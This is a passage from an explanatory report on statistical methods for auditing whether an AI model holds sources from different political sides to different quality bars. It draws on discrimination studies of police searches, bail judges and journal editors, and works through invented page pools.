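*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies a version of the test to accepting conference papers, a decision closer to choosing sources. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The study covers 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 whose reviewer scores were close to the cut-off, and uses later citations as one measure of quality.

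Accepted papers from outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries later received slightly more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores. The outcome test alone would indicate that the conference held them to a higher bar. But the acceptance rate for papers from these countries was also slightly higher, by 0.4 percentage points, than for other papers with the same scores, so the two rates together were inconclusive.

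The tests disagreed in the opposite way about prestige. At the same scores, the conference was 0.9 percentage points less likely to accept a paper if none of its authors worked at a top-25 institution. Once accepted, these papers received fewer citations. The benchmark test alone would have indicated discrimination.

Ibrahim and colleagues call their design "inspired by" the robust test. They compared acceptance rates among papers with similar scores, while the theorem uses unadjusted rates, so its guarantee doesn't carry over exactly. They also note that the test may not detect decision-makers using an author's institution as an accurate guide to quality. An assistant that uses an outlet's name this way could also pass.

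### How certain is a verdict?

Both differences have to be larger than chance would produce. Gaebler and Goel suggest calculating a one-sided *p*-value for each and using the larger.

Take the double standard with bars of 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, and suppose the auditor checks one claim on each cited page. The standard error of the accuracy gap is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 800) ≈ 0.019

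The accuracy gap of five percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard error of 1.9 points, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.004. The gap in citation rates is 60 points with a standard error of 1.8, so it is not in doubt. The accuracy gap is less certain because it is much smaller.

This calculation treats the 1,000 checks as independent, but pages from one outlet share writers, editors and sometimes mistakes. A newspaper that gets a figure wrong may repeat it in ten articles. Ten failed checks then reveal little more than one would. If each outlet supplies *m* cited pages, and the results of checks within an outlet have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of:

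√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 20 pages per outlet and a correlation of only 0.10, the factor is 1.7. The standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.2 points and the *p*-value rises to about 0.06, so the auditor could no longer report a double standard at the usual 5% threshold. Two news agencies dominate Yang's data, which suggests that real citations may be more concentrated than this.

Corrections for such groupings become unreliable when there are few groups. Ibrahim and colleagues had only seven conference years, and in early runs the standard formula gave values that were missing or implausibly small. Among other additional checks, they shuffled the group labels thousands of times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. The prestige gap in acceptance rates did not pass this check in the 2019–2025 data, but it did among papers submitted for 2026. An auditor of sources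 could do the same, but should shuffle the side labels among whole outlets rather than single pages.

### A false alarm under one bar

Now consider a different pool, again with 1,000 pages from each side.

| Quality *q* | Side A | Side B | B's share of the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 pages | 500 pages | 83% |
| 0.75 | 700 pages | 100 pages | 12.5% |
| 0.55 | 200 pages | 400 pages | 67% |

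The assistant applies a bar of 0.70 to both sides. It cites 80% of A's pages (800), and 77.5% of those are accurate. It cites 60% of B's pages (600), and 91.7% of those are accurate. Because B has the lower citation rate and the higher accuracy, the test wrongly indicates a double standard.

The test fails because B's share of the pages falls and then rises as quality increases. Most of A's pages are of middling quality and just clear the bar, while B's are mostly excellent or poor. More data would not help. The accuracy gap is already more than seven times its standard error, so this false alarm looks much more convincing than the real double standard did.

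Gaebler and Goel give a similar example with loans. A bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It approves 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The second group has more very safe and very risky applicants, so loan officers can more easily tell which of them will default.

Political sources could look like this if one side had a few careful newspapers and many careless blogs, while the other had mostly middling outlets. They could also look like this if the two sides were equally good but the assistant knew one side's sources better.

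Suppose each side has 500 pages of quality 0.95 and 500 of quality 0.55. The assistant knows B's outlets well enough to tell the good pages from the poor ones, but it can't do this for A, so its best estimate for every A page is the average, 0.75. If it cites every page from either side with an estimated quality of at least 0.70, it cites all of A's pages, which are 75% accurate, and only B's 500 good ones, which are 95% accurate. The test again indicates a higher bar for B.

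Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the auditor means by quality. The assistant applied the same bar to its estimates for both sources, and those estimates were correct on average. But it cited 500 poor pages from A and rejected 500 equally poor pages from B. The remedy is to give the assistant better information about A's outlets, since changing the bar could make this worse. With a bar of 0.80, the assistant would reject all of A's pages, including the 500 excellent ones, leaving the auditor no cited A pages to check.

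Decision-makers may also ignore relevant evidence in order to discriminate. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which American lenders ignored evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

Using different standards for different topics can also produce a positive test result. An assistant might reasonably require a quality of 0.90 for medical questions and 0.70 for sport, whichever side a page comes from. If most of B's pages are about medicine and most of A's are about sport, B will tend to have the lower citation rate and the higher accuracy. Running the test separately for each topic avoids this problem, but it can also hide a double standard. Gaebler and Goel give the example of officers who search on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods where many minorities live, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. A comparison within neighbourhoods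 would not detect this double standard.

A side with many excellent and many poor pages is less likely to cause a false alarm when the assistant is very selective. If the bar in the last table were 0.80 for both sides, the assistant would cite 10% of A's pages and 50% of B's, all of them 95% accurate, and there would be no verdict. A false alarm is more likely with an assistant that cites most of what it finds than with one that cites three pages out of 26. Before relying on a verdict, an auditor could use even rough outlet ratings to check whether the side with the lower citation rate has unusually many excellent pages and unusually many poor ones.

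## What can be learned from the pages the assistant passed over?

Nobody learns whether a car held drugs if police let the driver go without a search, or whether an applicant would have repaid a loan if the bank refused it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the label) is known only for the cases the decision-maker selected. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a decision system then come from the same system the researcher wants to improve.

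Source auditors can largely avoid this problem because the pages an assistant passed over are still on the web, and a fact-checker can test their claims in the same way as those on cited pages. The auditor needs the candidate pool, so this works with OpenAI's list of consulted pages or a home-built search tool, but not with Gemini. If checking every uncited page is impractical, a random sample is enough.

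The threshold test and the robust outcome test both rely on assumptions in place of missing outcomes. An auditor who has those outcomes can compare equally good pages directly.

### A selection curve for each side

A selection curve shows the probability that the assistant cites a page, as a function of the page's quality:

*c<sub>s</sub>*(*q*) = Pr(cited | side *s*, quality *q*)

With a sharp bar, the curve is 0 below *t<sub>s</sub>* and 1 at or above it. If the assistant applies the same bar to both sides, the two curves coincide, even if one side has far more good pages. The height of the curve at 0.75 depends only on how the assistant treats pages of that quality, so infra-marginality can't distort it.

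The curves can reveal a double standard that the simpler tests miss. Suppose the assistant applies a quality bar of 0.70 to side A in the invented pool. For side B, it cites every page of quality 0.95 but only one in three pages of quality 0.75.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited at quality 0.95 | 600 of 600 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Cited at quality 0.75 | 200 of 200 (100%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
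| Cited at quality 0.55 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 500 |
| Overall citation rate | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy of cited pages | 90% | 88.3% |

B's cited pages are slightly less accurate than A's, so the outcome test suggests that the assistant favours B. The robust outcome test is inconclusive because B has both the lower citation rate and the lower accuracy. But among pages with a quality of 0.75, the assistant cites all of A's and a third of B's.

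Curves drawn from real data can cross. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) plotted how often New York police frisked pedestrians against each person's estimated probability of carrying a weapon. At every level of risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones. But the curves for Black and Hispanic pedestrians crossed, with officers frisking Hispanic people more often at low risk and Black people more often at high risk.

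If the curves for two political sides crossed, the assistant might favour A's middling pages and B's excellent ones. The average gap could then favour either side, or be zero, depending on how many pages of each quality went into it. Even when the curves don't cross, the mix of pages affects the size of the average gap. In the table, the two sides differ only at quality 0.75, by 67 percentage points. That difference averages 13 points over A's pages, 20 over B's and 17 over the whole pool, so the curves are more informative than any of these numbers.

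The New York curves were also rather flat, since officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If an assistant's curves were that flat, quality would have little influence on which pages it cited, and asking where it set its quality bar would make little sense.

### Strict and lenient judges

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial, and one risk of release is that police will arrest the defendant again before then. Researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) addressed this problem in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* by comparing judges of differing strictness. If judges hold Black defendants to a higher standard, Black defendants who barely qualify for release should be rearrested less often than white defendants who barely qualify.

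This is the same subtraction that gave the quality of the extra pages a more lenient assistant cited. For example, a strict judge might release 70 of 100 defendants, while a lenient judge releases 80 of another 100 similar defendants. If the lenient judge's group has two more rearrests, the rearrest rate at the margin, among the 10 extra defendants released, is 2 in 10, or 20%.

Arnold and colleagues applied this idea to about 256,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami. Both courts assigned cases to bail judges by rotation, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Moving a case from the strictest judge to the most lenient raised the chance of release by 54 percentage points.

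| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rearrest rate at the margin | 23.6% | 1.4% |

The gap of 22.2 points (*p* = 0.027) indicates that the judges held Black defendants to a much higher standard. A second version of the method, which gives every judge equal weight, produced a gap of 23.1 points. Released Black defendants were rearrested 1.9 points more often than released white defendants, so a comparison of simple averages suggests the opposite. Arnold and colleagues also applied Knowles and colleagues' test and Anwar and Fang's test to these data, and found no bias with either.

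Besides the rotation, the estimate assumes that judges affect rearrests only by releasing or detaining people, and that among defendants of the same race, a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Arnold and colleagues ranked the judges separately for each race because some were lenient towards one race and strict towards the other.

Assistants from different companies may well fail the second condition, because a lenient one can leave out an outlet that a strict one cites. An auditor could instead vary the strictness of a single assistant by giving it the same search results and asking for three sources in some runs and ten in others. The additional pages in the longer lists would be the marginal ones. The auditor would need to check the accuracy of only the cited pages.

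### When the marginal cases mislead

Canay and colleagues object that marginal cases can mislead when the decision-maker considers something besides the outcome, and this objection applies to the bail study too. For example, a judge might tolerate more risk from defendants who have jobs or children. Marginal defendants of different races could then have different rearrest rates even if the judge ignored race.

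Canay and colleagues prove that when the bar depends on more than the group, the difference between the marginal cases can be positive, negative or zero, whether or not the decision-maker is biased. The test works if the bar depends only on the group, because the difference between the marginal cases then equals the difference between the bars.

According to Canay and colleagues, the bail researchers responded by changing their definition of bias. Under the new definition, a judge is biased if they apply different standards to the marginal defendants of each race, whatever else distinguishes those defendants. This makes the test valid by definition, but a judge can now count as biased even if they would treat a Black and a white defendant with the same record identically.

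Comparing marginal pages also fails to detect the double standard of the invented assistant that cites a third of B's middling pages, because the weakest pages it cites have a quality of 0.75 on both sides. The assistant differs in how many of these pages it accepts from each side, so an auditor has to count the rejected ones too.

### Adjusting for the wrong things

An assistant might treat B's middling pages this way even if it pays no attention to sides. Suppose it requires a quality of 0.70 from outlets that other websites cite often and 0.80 from all other outlets. All of A's pages of quality 0.75 come from often-cited outlets, but only 100 of B's 300 do. This rule produces exactly the citations in the table.

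An auditor might think it fair to adjust for how often an outlet is already cited.

| Pages of quality 0.75 | Cited from A | Cited from B |
|---|---|---|
| Often-cited outlets | 200 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Other outlets | no pages | 0 of 200 |

Within each row the sides no longer differ, so the adjusted benchmark test finds nothing. Yet the 200 rejected pages were as accurate as those the assistant cited. The law professor Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias, the counterpart of omitted-variable bias. It arises when the analyst controls for something that affects the decision but has no bearing on merit.

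The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, and far fewer of its Black employees had one. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap, even though the employees were challenging the diploma rule itself.

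American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The assistant's rule about often-cited outlets would be a case of disparate impact. Comparing pages of equal quality reveals both kinds but doesn't distinguish them, so an auditor who finds a gap still has to find out whether the assistant reacts to the side a page takes or to something correlated with it.

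Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression to avoid included-variable bias. For citations, the steps would be:

1. Estimate each page's quality from all the available information, including its side and how often other websites cite the outlet.
2. Compare the sides' citation rates, adjusting only for estimated quality.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the estimates missed something important.

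In the second step, the regression has the form

log-odds of citation = θ<sub>*s*</sub> + *g*(estimated quality)

where θ<sub>*s*</sub> measures the advantage or disadvantage of side *s* among equally good pages, and *g* is a flexible curve. An outlet's existing citations can influence the result only through the quality estimate. If often-cited outlets are more accurate, their pages get higher estimates and the assistant has a good reason to prefer them. If they aren't, the variable drops out in the first step and can't hide anything in the second.

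The choice of adjustment made a large difference in Jung and colleagues' analysis of 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2008 to 2011.

| Adjustment | Odds that officers frisked Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 times |

Officers often gave "furtive movements" as a reason for a stop. That reason was correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly, so controlling for it hid part of the racial disparity. Adjusting for risk alone made the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people they stopped).

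The New York study still had to deal with selective labels, because the researchers could learn about weapons only from the people officers frisked. They assumed that people with the same records whom officers didn't frisk posed the same risk. That assumption would fail if an officer noticed something unrecorded, such as a suspicious answer. In the third step, the researchers therefore supposed that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. An auditor can avoid most of this uncertainty by basing the quality estimates on a random sample of the whole pool, including both cited and uncited pages.

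However, an assistant may legitimately pass over an accurate page because it is out of date or answers a slightly different question. Jung and colleagues faced a similar issue with location, since police might reasonably frisk more readily in some neighbourhoods. When they added location to the regression, the odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people and stayed at 2.0 for Black people. An auditor can add relevance and date in the same way, but each addition needs a reason because it may bring back some included-variable bias.

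Grossman, Nyarko and Goel suggest a further check in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, based on the legal question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Using about 1.5 million California stops from 2022, they looked for search policies that would find more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities, and found some.

The same check works on the invented assistant. It cites 1,100 pages in total, 800 of quality 0.95 and 300 of quality 0.75. If it drew those 300 at the same rate from A's and B's pages of that quality, it would take 120 from A and 180 from B. The citation rates would then be 72% and 38% instead of 80% and 30%, with the same number of citations and the same overall accuracy. The existing disparity is therefore larger than accuracy requires. It also doesn't lower the assistant's average accuracy, which helps explain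 why an outcome test has trouble detecting it.

### False gaps from noisy quality scores

Selection curves depend on good scores of page quality, and the crudest score is a single fact-check. An auditor might check one claim on every page, keep the pages where the claim was correct, and compare how many of those pages the assistant cited from each side.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) apply a related approach to bail decisions in New York City. They compare release rates among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, and attribute two thirds of the racial gap in release rates to disparate impact. Grossman and colleagues argue that such comparisons reintroduce the problem of infra-marginality, because they depend on each group's risk distribution as well as the judge's rule.

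The fair assistant in the base case already showed a false gap between A and B among pages that fail a single check. It also shows one among pages that pass, citing 87% of A's and 60% of B's. More than half of the pages of quality 0.55 pass the check, and B has many more of these pages than A, so the auditor counts many of B's poor pages as good.

Rating the pages more carefully reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the auditor assigns the correct quality level to 80% of pages and each of the two wrong levels to 10%, with no bias towards either side. The assistant still applies the same bar for true quality to both sides.

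| Auditor's rating | Cited from A | Cited from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 of 520 (96%) | 190 of 240 (79%) |
| 0.75 | 220 of 240 (92%) | 260 of 310 (84%) |
| 0.55 | 80 of 240 (33%) | 50 of 450 (11%) |

The assistant now seems to discriminate against B at every level, because B has more poor pages and so more of them are rated highly by mistake. Of the 240 B pages rated 0.95, 50 really have a quality of 0.55, compared with 20 of the 520 A pages with that rating. Errors in the other direction help A, because some of its many excellent pages are rated 0.55 and cited anyway.

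Random errors in quality scores create a false gap against the side with the lower average quality. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Ratings biased against one side are another source of error.

Risk-adjusted regression corrects part of the error by including a page's side in the quality estimate. Pages rated 0.95 would get an estimate of 0.93 if they came from A and 0.84 if they came from B. But the assistant cites a smaller share of those B pages (79%) than of the A pages rated 0.75 (92%), even though the corrected estimate for those A pages is only 0.78. A group of pages that averages 0.84 can still contain many below the bar.

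Checking more claims per page is the most direct remedy. With 20 claims on a page of quality 0.75, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.10

That is half the distance to the next quality level, so some mistakes would remain even after 40,000 checks on the pool of 2,000 pages. It takes less work to rate a small sample of pages very thoroughly, learn how often the ordinary ratings are wrong, and calculate the gap a fair assistant would show. With the error rates above, that gap would be eight points among pages rated 0.75. The assistant that cites only a third of B's middling pages would show 92% for A and 32% for B, a gap of 60 points, which is too large for errors in the ratings to explain.

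### Replaying the same search results

Even with perfect scores, a single run shows only whether the assistant cited a page that time. In their CITECHOICE audit, Selvam and Ghosh measured how much this varies. GPT-5.4 first searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions on subjects such as travel, health and home repair. They then froze each conversation once the model had all its search results and had it write the answer again without further searching.

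When they repeated 120 of these runs with nothing changed, the model's decision on whether to cite a particular page changed in 15% of them. Repeated runs can therefore help an auditor find marginal sources. If the model cites a page with probability *p* in each run, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 50%, when *p* is one half, and zero if the model always or never cites the page. Two runs reveal little about any one page, but with 20 runs an auditor could sort pages into those that the model cites nearly always, nearly never or about half the time. Pages in the last group are close to the bar, and the auditor could compare their quality on each side of the issue without a second assistant.

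Replays can also help explain a selection curve. An assistant that cites a third of B's pages of quality 0.75 might cite each page in a third of runs, or always cite the same 100 and never the other 200. The second pattern would suggest that it relies on some other feature, such as the outlet's fame, and the auditor could look for what the 100 pages have in common.

CITECHOICE mainly tested whether the presentation of a page affects its citations. Selvam and Ghosh selected 113 pairs of pages that were returned by the same search and supported the same fact. A human reviewer who didn't know which pages the model had cited later confirmed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of the pairs. The researchers had one page in each pair rewritten in two versions with the same content, one as continuous prose and the other as structured text with headings and lists. They also swapped the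 order of the two pages.

| Effect on the rewritten page | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Structured text: citations per answer | +0.50 | +0.20 to +0.84 |
| Structured text: chance of at least one citation | +4.5 points | −1.4 to +10.4 |
| Placed above the other page: chance of at least one citation | +7.9 points | +1.1 to +14.9 |
| The same swap in 56 other pairs, with the original text | 0.0 points | −5.4 to +5.4 |

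The model cited a structured page more often within an answer, and the total number of citations stayed about the same. It is less clear that structure makes a page more likely to be cited at all. An auditor who counts every link could therefore find a gap between two sides because one side's outlets use more headings and lists. Whether the model cited each page at least once is a better measure of the quality bar, though the interval does not rule out an effect of structure of up to 10 points on this measure.

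For some pages, the format seemed to determine whether the model cited them. In one pair, both pages came from the US State Department and explained that some countries require six months of validity on a passport. The model cited one of them only when it was in structured form, regardless of the order of the pages, and cited the other every time. But such cases don't establish a simple rule. Turning the prose version into a list with one sentence per line, without changing the words, raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points across all the pairs. In the subset that Selvam and Ghosh ran again, the effect was negative both times.

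The results on order suggest that adjusting for rank could mislead. In the original searches, the model cited 85% of pages that first appeared in first place and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth. Moving the same page up or down had a much smaller effect, or none, so most of the raw difference probably arises because the search tool tends to put more suitable pages first. In a replay, the auditor can shuffle the order at random and give both sides' pages the same plain format, instead of correcting for differences in order and format afterwards.

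CITECHOICE didn't compare political sides, but its way of pairing pages could be used to do so. An auditor could match a page from A with an equally accurate page from B that supports the same fact, and replay the answer many times. Both pages would then be relevant, which removes one of the hidden factors that worry Canay and colleagues. The test would still cover only the choice among retrieved pages, and small gaps would be hard to detect. CITECHOICE's 113 pairs covered 89 independent facts, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more on whether the model cites a page.

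## What happened when journal editors were tested this way?

Journal editors, like assistants, pick a few texts from many candidates. Economists have run outcome tests on editors' publication decisions, measuring quality by later citations, where a source audit would use accuracy.

### Comparing articles that got the same treatment

Besides accepting or rejecting articles, journal editors decide where each one goes in the issue and how long it can be, based on how good they think it is. In *A Citation-Based Test for Discrimination at Economics and Finance Journals*, Smart and Waldfogel (1996) found that placement and length were highly correlated with later citations. They therefore compared articles with the same placement and length. If one group's articles were later cited more than the others, the editors had probably underrated that group.

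This reduces infra-marginality because editors probably consider articles they treat the same way about equally good. The average no longer mixes articles that barely got in with the best of the year.

The same idea works in the base case of the invented pool, where the fair assistant's cited pages are 90% accurate for side A and 83% for side B. Suppose the assistant names pages with at least a 90% chance of being accurate in the text of its answer and lists the other cited pages at the end. For both sides, the pages named in the text are then 95% accurate and the listed pages are 75% accurate, so the false gap disappears when each group is compared separately.

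The categories have to be narrow, though. If the assistant cited every page at 0.50 or above and named those at 0.70 or above, A's named pages would again be 90% accurate and B's 83%. The test can also miss a double standard in which pages get cited at all. If the bar for being cited were 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B, but the bar for being named were 0.90 for both, the named pages would still be equally accurate, and the list at the end would contain no B pages to compare with A's.

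Smart and Waldfogel tested for bias based on authors' gender, institutional prestige and ties to the editor, and on whether their articles were theoretical or empirical. They were surprised to find that editors favoured authors from outside the top institutions. Articles by these authors received fewer citations than others that editors had treated the same way.

That conclusion assumes that scholars don't cite people at famous departments just for their fame. Card and DellaVigna later examined a similar question about prolific authors and found that editors discounted these authors' citations by up to 80% when deciding which papers to take further. They then showed specialists matched pairs of papers and asked how many citations each deserved relative to the other. They found no sign in the answers that prolific authors received too many. This makes it more plausible that editors favour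 less established authors, although being prolific is not the same as being at a top institution.

For an assistant, the counterparts of an article's place and length would be the order of the sources, how often the answer links to each one, and whether it names the source in the text. This test needs only the cited pages, so auditors could also use it on consumer apps and Gemini.

Anyone comparing equally prominent pages would first have to check that more prominent pages are more accurate. A source may come first only because the answer covers its subject first. Selvam and Ghosh also found that GPT-5.4 linked more often to pages with headings and lists. If prominence depends little on how the assistant judges quality, comparing equally prominent pages won't reduce infra-marginality.

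Appearing first in an issue can also increase a paper's citations. Between 1975 and 1997, the *European Economic Review* arranged some issues alphabetically by the first author's surname. VoxEU's *Are leading academic papers really better quality* reports that the lead article gained 1.9 extra citations in those issues and 2.8 in issues where the editors chose the order. About two thirds of its advantage therefore came from going first. So part of the correlation that Smart and Waldfogel relied on may reflect position rather than the editors' judgement. Auditors would have the same problem if they measured quality by readers' clicks, but not if they measured accuracy, because moving a page up the list doesn't make its claims more accurate.

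### Editors who share an author's politics

The closest human parallel to an audit of political sources is the selection of articles by student editors at American law reviews. In *Political Ideology and the Law Review Selection Process*, Chilton, Masur and Rozema (2020) matched data on the politics of editors and the authors they published at 15 top law reviews from 1990 to 2005. Reviews with more conservative editors accepted a larger share of articles by conservative authors.

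The editors might have favoured authors who agreed with them, or they might have been better at judging arguments from their own side. Chilton and colleagues concluded that the second explanation was right. By Becker's reasoning, if editors had favoured some authors, those authors' articles should have received fewer citations on average. *Does ideology influence editors' law review picks?*, an ABA Journal article about an early draft of the study, reported instead that accepted articles received fewer citations the further apart the editors and authors were politically.

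The draft had a different title, *Political Discrimination in the Law Review Selection Process*, and the University of Chicago's repository now lists it as withdrawn without giving a reason. Blackman (2018), in *Political Discrimination in the Law Review Editor Selection Process*, quoted the draft as attributing the pattern to "information-based rather than taste-based discrimination". The published article keeps that conclusion, but press figures from 2018 come from the draft and may have changed.

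The citation pattern is good evidence against favouritism by editors who judge both sides equally well. It is much weaker evidence that there was no favouritism, because editors who judge one side's papers more accurately can hold that side to a lower standard without it showing in the citations.

Suppose an assistant knows side A's outlets better than side B's. Each side has 1,000 pages with the same mix of quality: 400 at 0.95, 200 at 0.75 and 400 at 0.55. The assistant estimates the quality of A's pages perfectly. It can sort B's pages only roughly, into groups of 400, 200 and 400 with average quality of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

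| Bars applied to the assistant's estimates | Cited from A | Accuracy | Cited from B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for both sides | 600 pages | 88% | 600 pages | 82% |
| 0.70 for A, 0.80 for B | 600 pages | 88% | 400 pages | 85% |

With the unequal bars, the assistant rejects 200 pages from B that it considers as good as 200 pages it cites from A. Yet it cites more pages from A, and those pages are more accurate, which is the same pattern as at the law reviews. The assistant is good at judging A's pages and also favours them, but an auditor who saw only these results could conclude that it was good at judging them and showed no favouritism.

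Unequal skill can also mislead the robust outcome test, though here that test would give no verdict, because A has both the higher citation rate and the higher accuracy. The robust test can't be run for the law reviews, because it needs decision rates. Gaebler and Goel list the studies by Chilton and colleagues and by Smart and Waldfogel among those that use the outcome test without reporting these rates. The law review data cover accepted articles, so a larger share of conservative authors could partly reflect more submissions from conservatives.

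Skill and favouritism do occur together. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health. They were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved decisions at least as much as their bias worsened them, so replacing these reviewers with impartial ones might have led to worse decisions.

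Politics could also influence the citations. In the draft's data, only 22% of editors and 15% of authors were conservative, so conservatives probably wrote most of the articles furthest from a board's politics. If a largely liberal profession cites conservative articles less for political reasons, those distant articles would tend to get fewer citations even if editors judged both sides equally well. To rule this out, a study would need to compare authors with the same politics under different boards.

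Auditors can check the uncited pages, so they can investigate unequal skill more directly than the law review researchers could. In the example with unequal bars, A's cited pages are 33 percentage points more accurate than its uncited ones, compared with 17 points for B, which suggests the assistant is better at judging A's pages. To find the lower bar, auditors could ask the assistant for shorter lists and see which pages it drops first. The weakest cited pages average 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B.

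### When the rejected papers are on record

Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2020), in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, had information that the other studies lacked. Their records of nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals included the referees' recommendations, the editors' decisions and the later citations of every paper, published or not.

Their test compares what predicts citations with what predicts the editor's decision to invite a revised version. In simplified form:

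- citations = λ<sub>F</sub> × (female authors) + λ<sub>R</sub> × (referees' support) + other factors
- editor's support = π<sub>F</sub> × (female authors) + π<sub>R</sub> × (referees' support) + other factors

An editor who wanted the most-cited papers would give each factor weight in proportion to how well it predicts citations:

π<sub>F</sub> / π<sub>R</sub> = λ<sub>F</sub> / λ<sub>R</sub>

If the ratio on the left is smaller, the editor holds women's papers to a higher bar, provided citations measure quality equally well for both sexes. Publication itself can attract citations, so the researchers corrected for this effect using differences in how lenient editors are.

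Papers by women received about 25% more citations than similar papers by men with the same referee evaluations, so λ<sub>F</sub> was positive. But editors mostly followed the referees and gave almost no weight to gender, so π<sub>F</sub> was close to zero. This made papers with female authors 1.7 percentage points less likely to get an invitation to revise than if editors had maximized citations. In their 2019 draft, Card and colleagues estimate a shortfall of about six points for papers written only by women (12.3% instead of 18.5%). Male and female referees rated women's papers alike, so comparing the two groups of referees, as Anwar and Fang compared police officers, would not have revealed the shortfall.

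Editors who ignored gender could still hold women's papers to a higher bar, because they relied on referees' ratings that understated how often other scholars would cite those papers. An assistant that ignores political side but relies on ratings biased against one side would likewise hold that side's sources to a higher bar.

The result depends on what the researchers adjusted for. Without adjustments, papers written only by women had the fewest citations. The order reversed once the researchers accounted for factors such as the authors' publication records, which strongly predict citations and are shorter for women on average. An auditor should therefore report both the raw and adjusted gaps, and say which adjustment changes the result.

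Noisy ratings are another possible explanation. In the invented pool, random rating errors left A's pages better on average than B's pages with the same rating. Someone who expected equally rated pages to be equally good would think the auditor had been too hard on A. Similarly, if women submit better papers than men with the same publication record, even unbiased referees could give equal ratings to papers that later receive different numbers of citations.

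### Do citations undervalue women's papers?

Hengel, Moon and Tol (2024), in *Gender and equality in economics and finance journals*, also concluded that journals hold women to a higher bar, using a different way round infra-marginality. They prove that a group faced the higher bar if the quality of each group's submissions follows a bell curve and three conditions hold:

1. The group's accepted papers are better on average.
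2. The quality of its accepted papers varies no more than that of the other group's.
3. Journals accept papers from both groups at the same rate.

The researchers tested the conditions on almost 130,000 manuscripts submitted to 32 economics and finance journals between 2002 and 2019. After adjusting for authors' reputations, they found that women's accepted papers received about 7% more citations than men's, and that their citation counts varied less. The journals accepted women's manuscripts at rates similar to or lower than men's.

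The second condition guards against a group with many excellent and many poor submissions. In the invented pool where the robust outcome test raised a false alarm, the quality of B's cited pages has a standard deviation of 0.075, compared with 0.066 for A's. B would fail the condition, so an auditor who applied it would not accuse the assistant of a double standard.

But that pool isn't bell-shaped, and real web pages may not be either. Hengel and Moon acknowledge in an article for ProMarket that equal standards could produce the same results if the distribution of quality in one group's submissions had several peaks.

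Both studies of women's papers also assume that citations measure quality fairly, or at least are not biased in women's favour. Card and colleagues surveyed 141 economists, who believed that women receive about 6% fewer citations than men for papers of equal quality. Hengel and colleagues point to research showing that men are less likely than women to cite women's papers, even when the papers are very similar. If citations undervalue women's work, the true gap in quality is larger than the gap in citations, and the case for a higher bar is stronger.

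But women's papers could attract extra citations for reasons other than quality. Card and colleagues considered whether women more often write empirical papers or choose subjects that other economists cite heavily. In the 1,719 published papers they checked, papers written only by women had a citation advantage of about 13%. Adjusting for how theoretical or empirical the papers were reduced that advantage to about 9%, but both estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

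A biased measure of quality can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Suppose fact-checkers are known to be harsher on side B, and B's cited pages still score higher than A's. Correcting for the bias would widen the gap. If B's pages scored lower, the harsher checks alone might be the reason. With political sources, people disagree about which side the fact-checkers are harder on, so an auditor can't assume the direction.

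## How can a source's quality be measured without taking sides?

When police search a car, they either find contraband or they don't, but somebody has to judge whether a web page is good, and that person may have political views. Random errors in these judgements create false gaps between two sides. Errors that favour one side can be worse, because they can also hide a real double standard.

### What biased ratings do to the tests

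In the earlier example with the invented pool, the assistant applies a bar of 0.70 to side A and 0.80 to side B, so it rejects B's 300 pages of quality 0.75. Suppose the raters dislike B's outlets and score those pages 0.55.

| Rated quality | Cited from A | Cited from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 of 600 | 200 of 200 |
| 0.75 | 200 of 200 | no pages |
| 0.55 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 |

The higher bar for B excludes exactly the pages that the raters marked down, so the assistant seems to treat the sides alike at every level. An auditor who trusts the ratings will conclude that it applies a single bar of 0.70.

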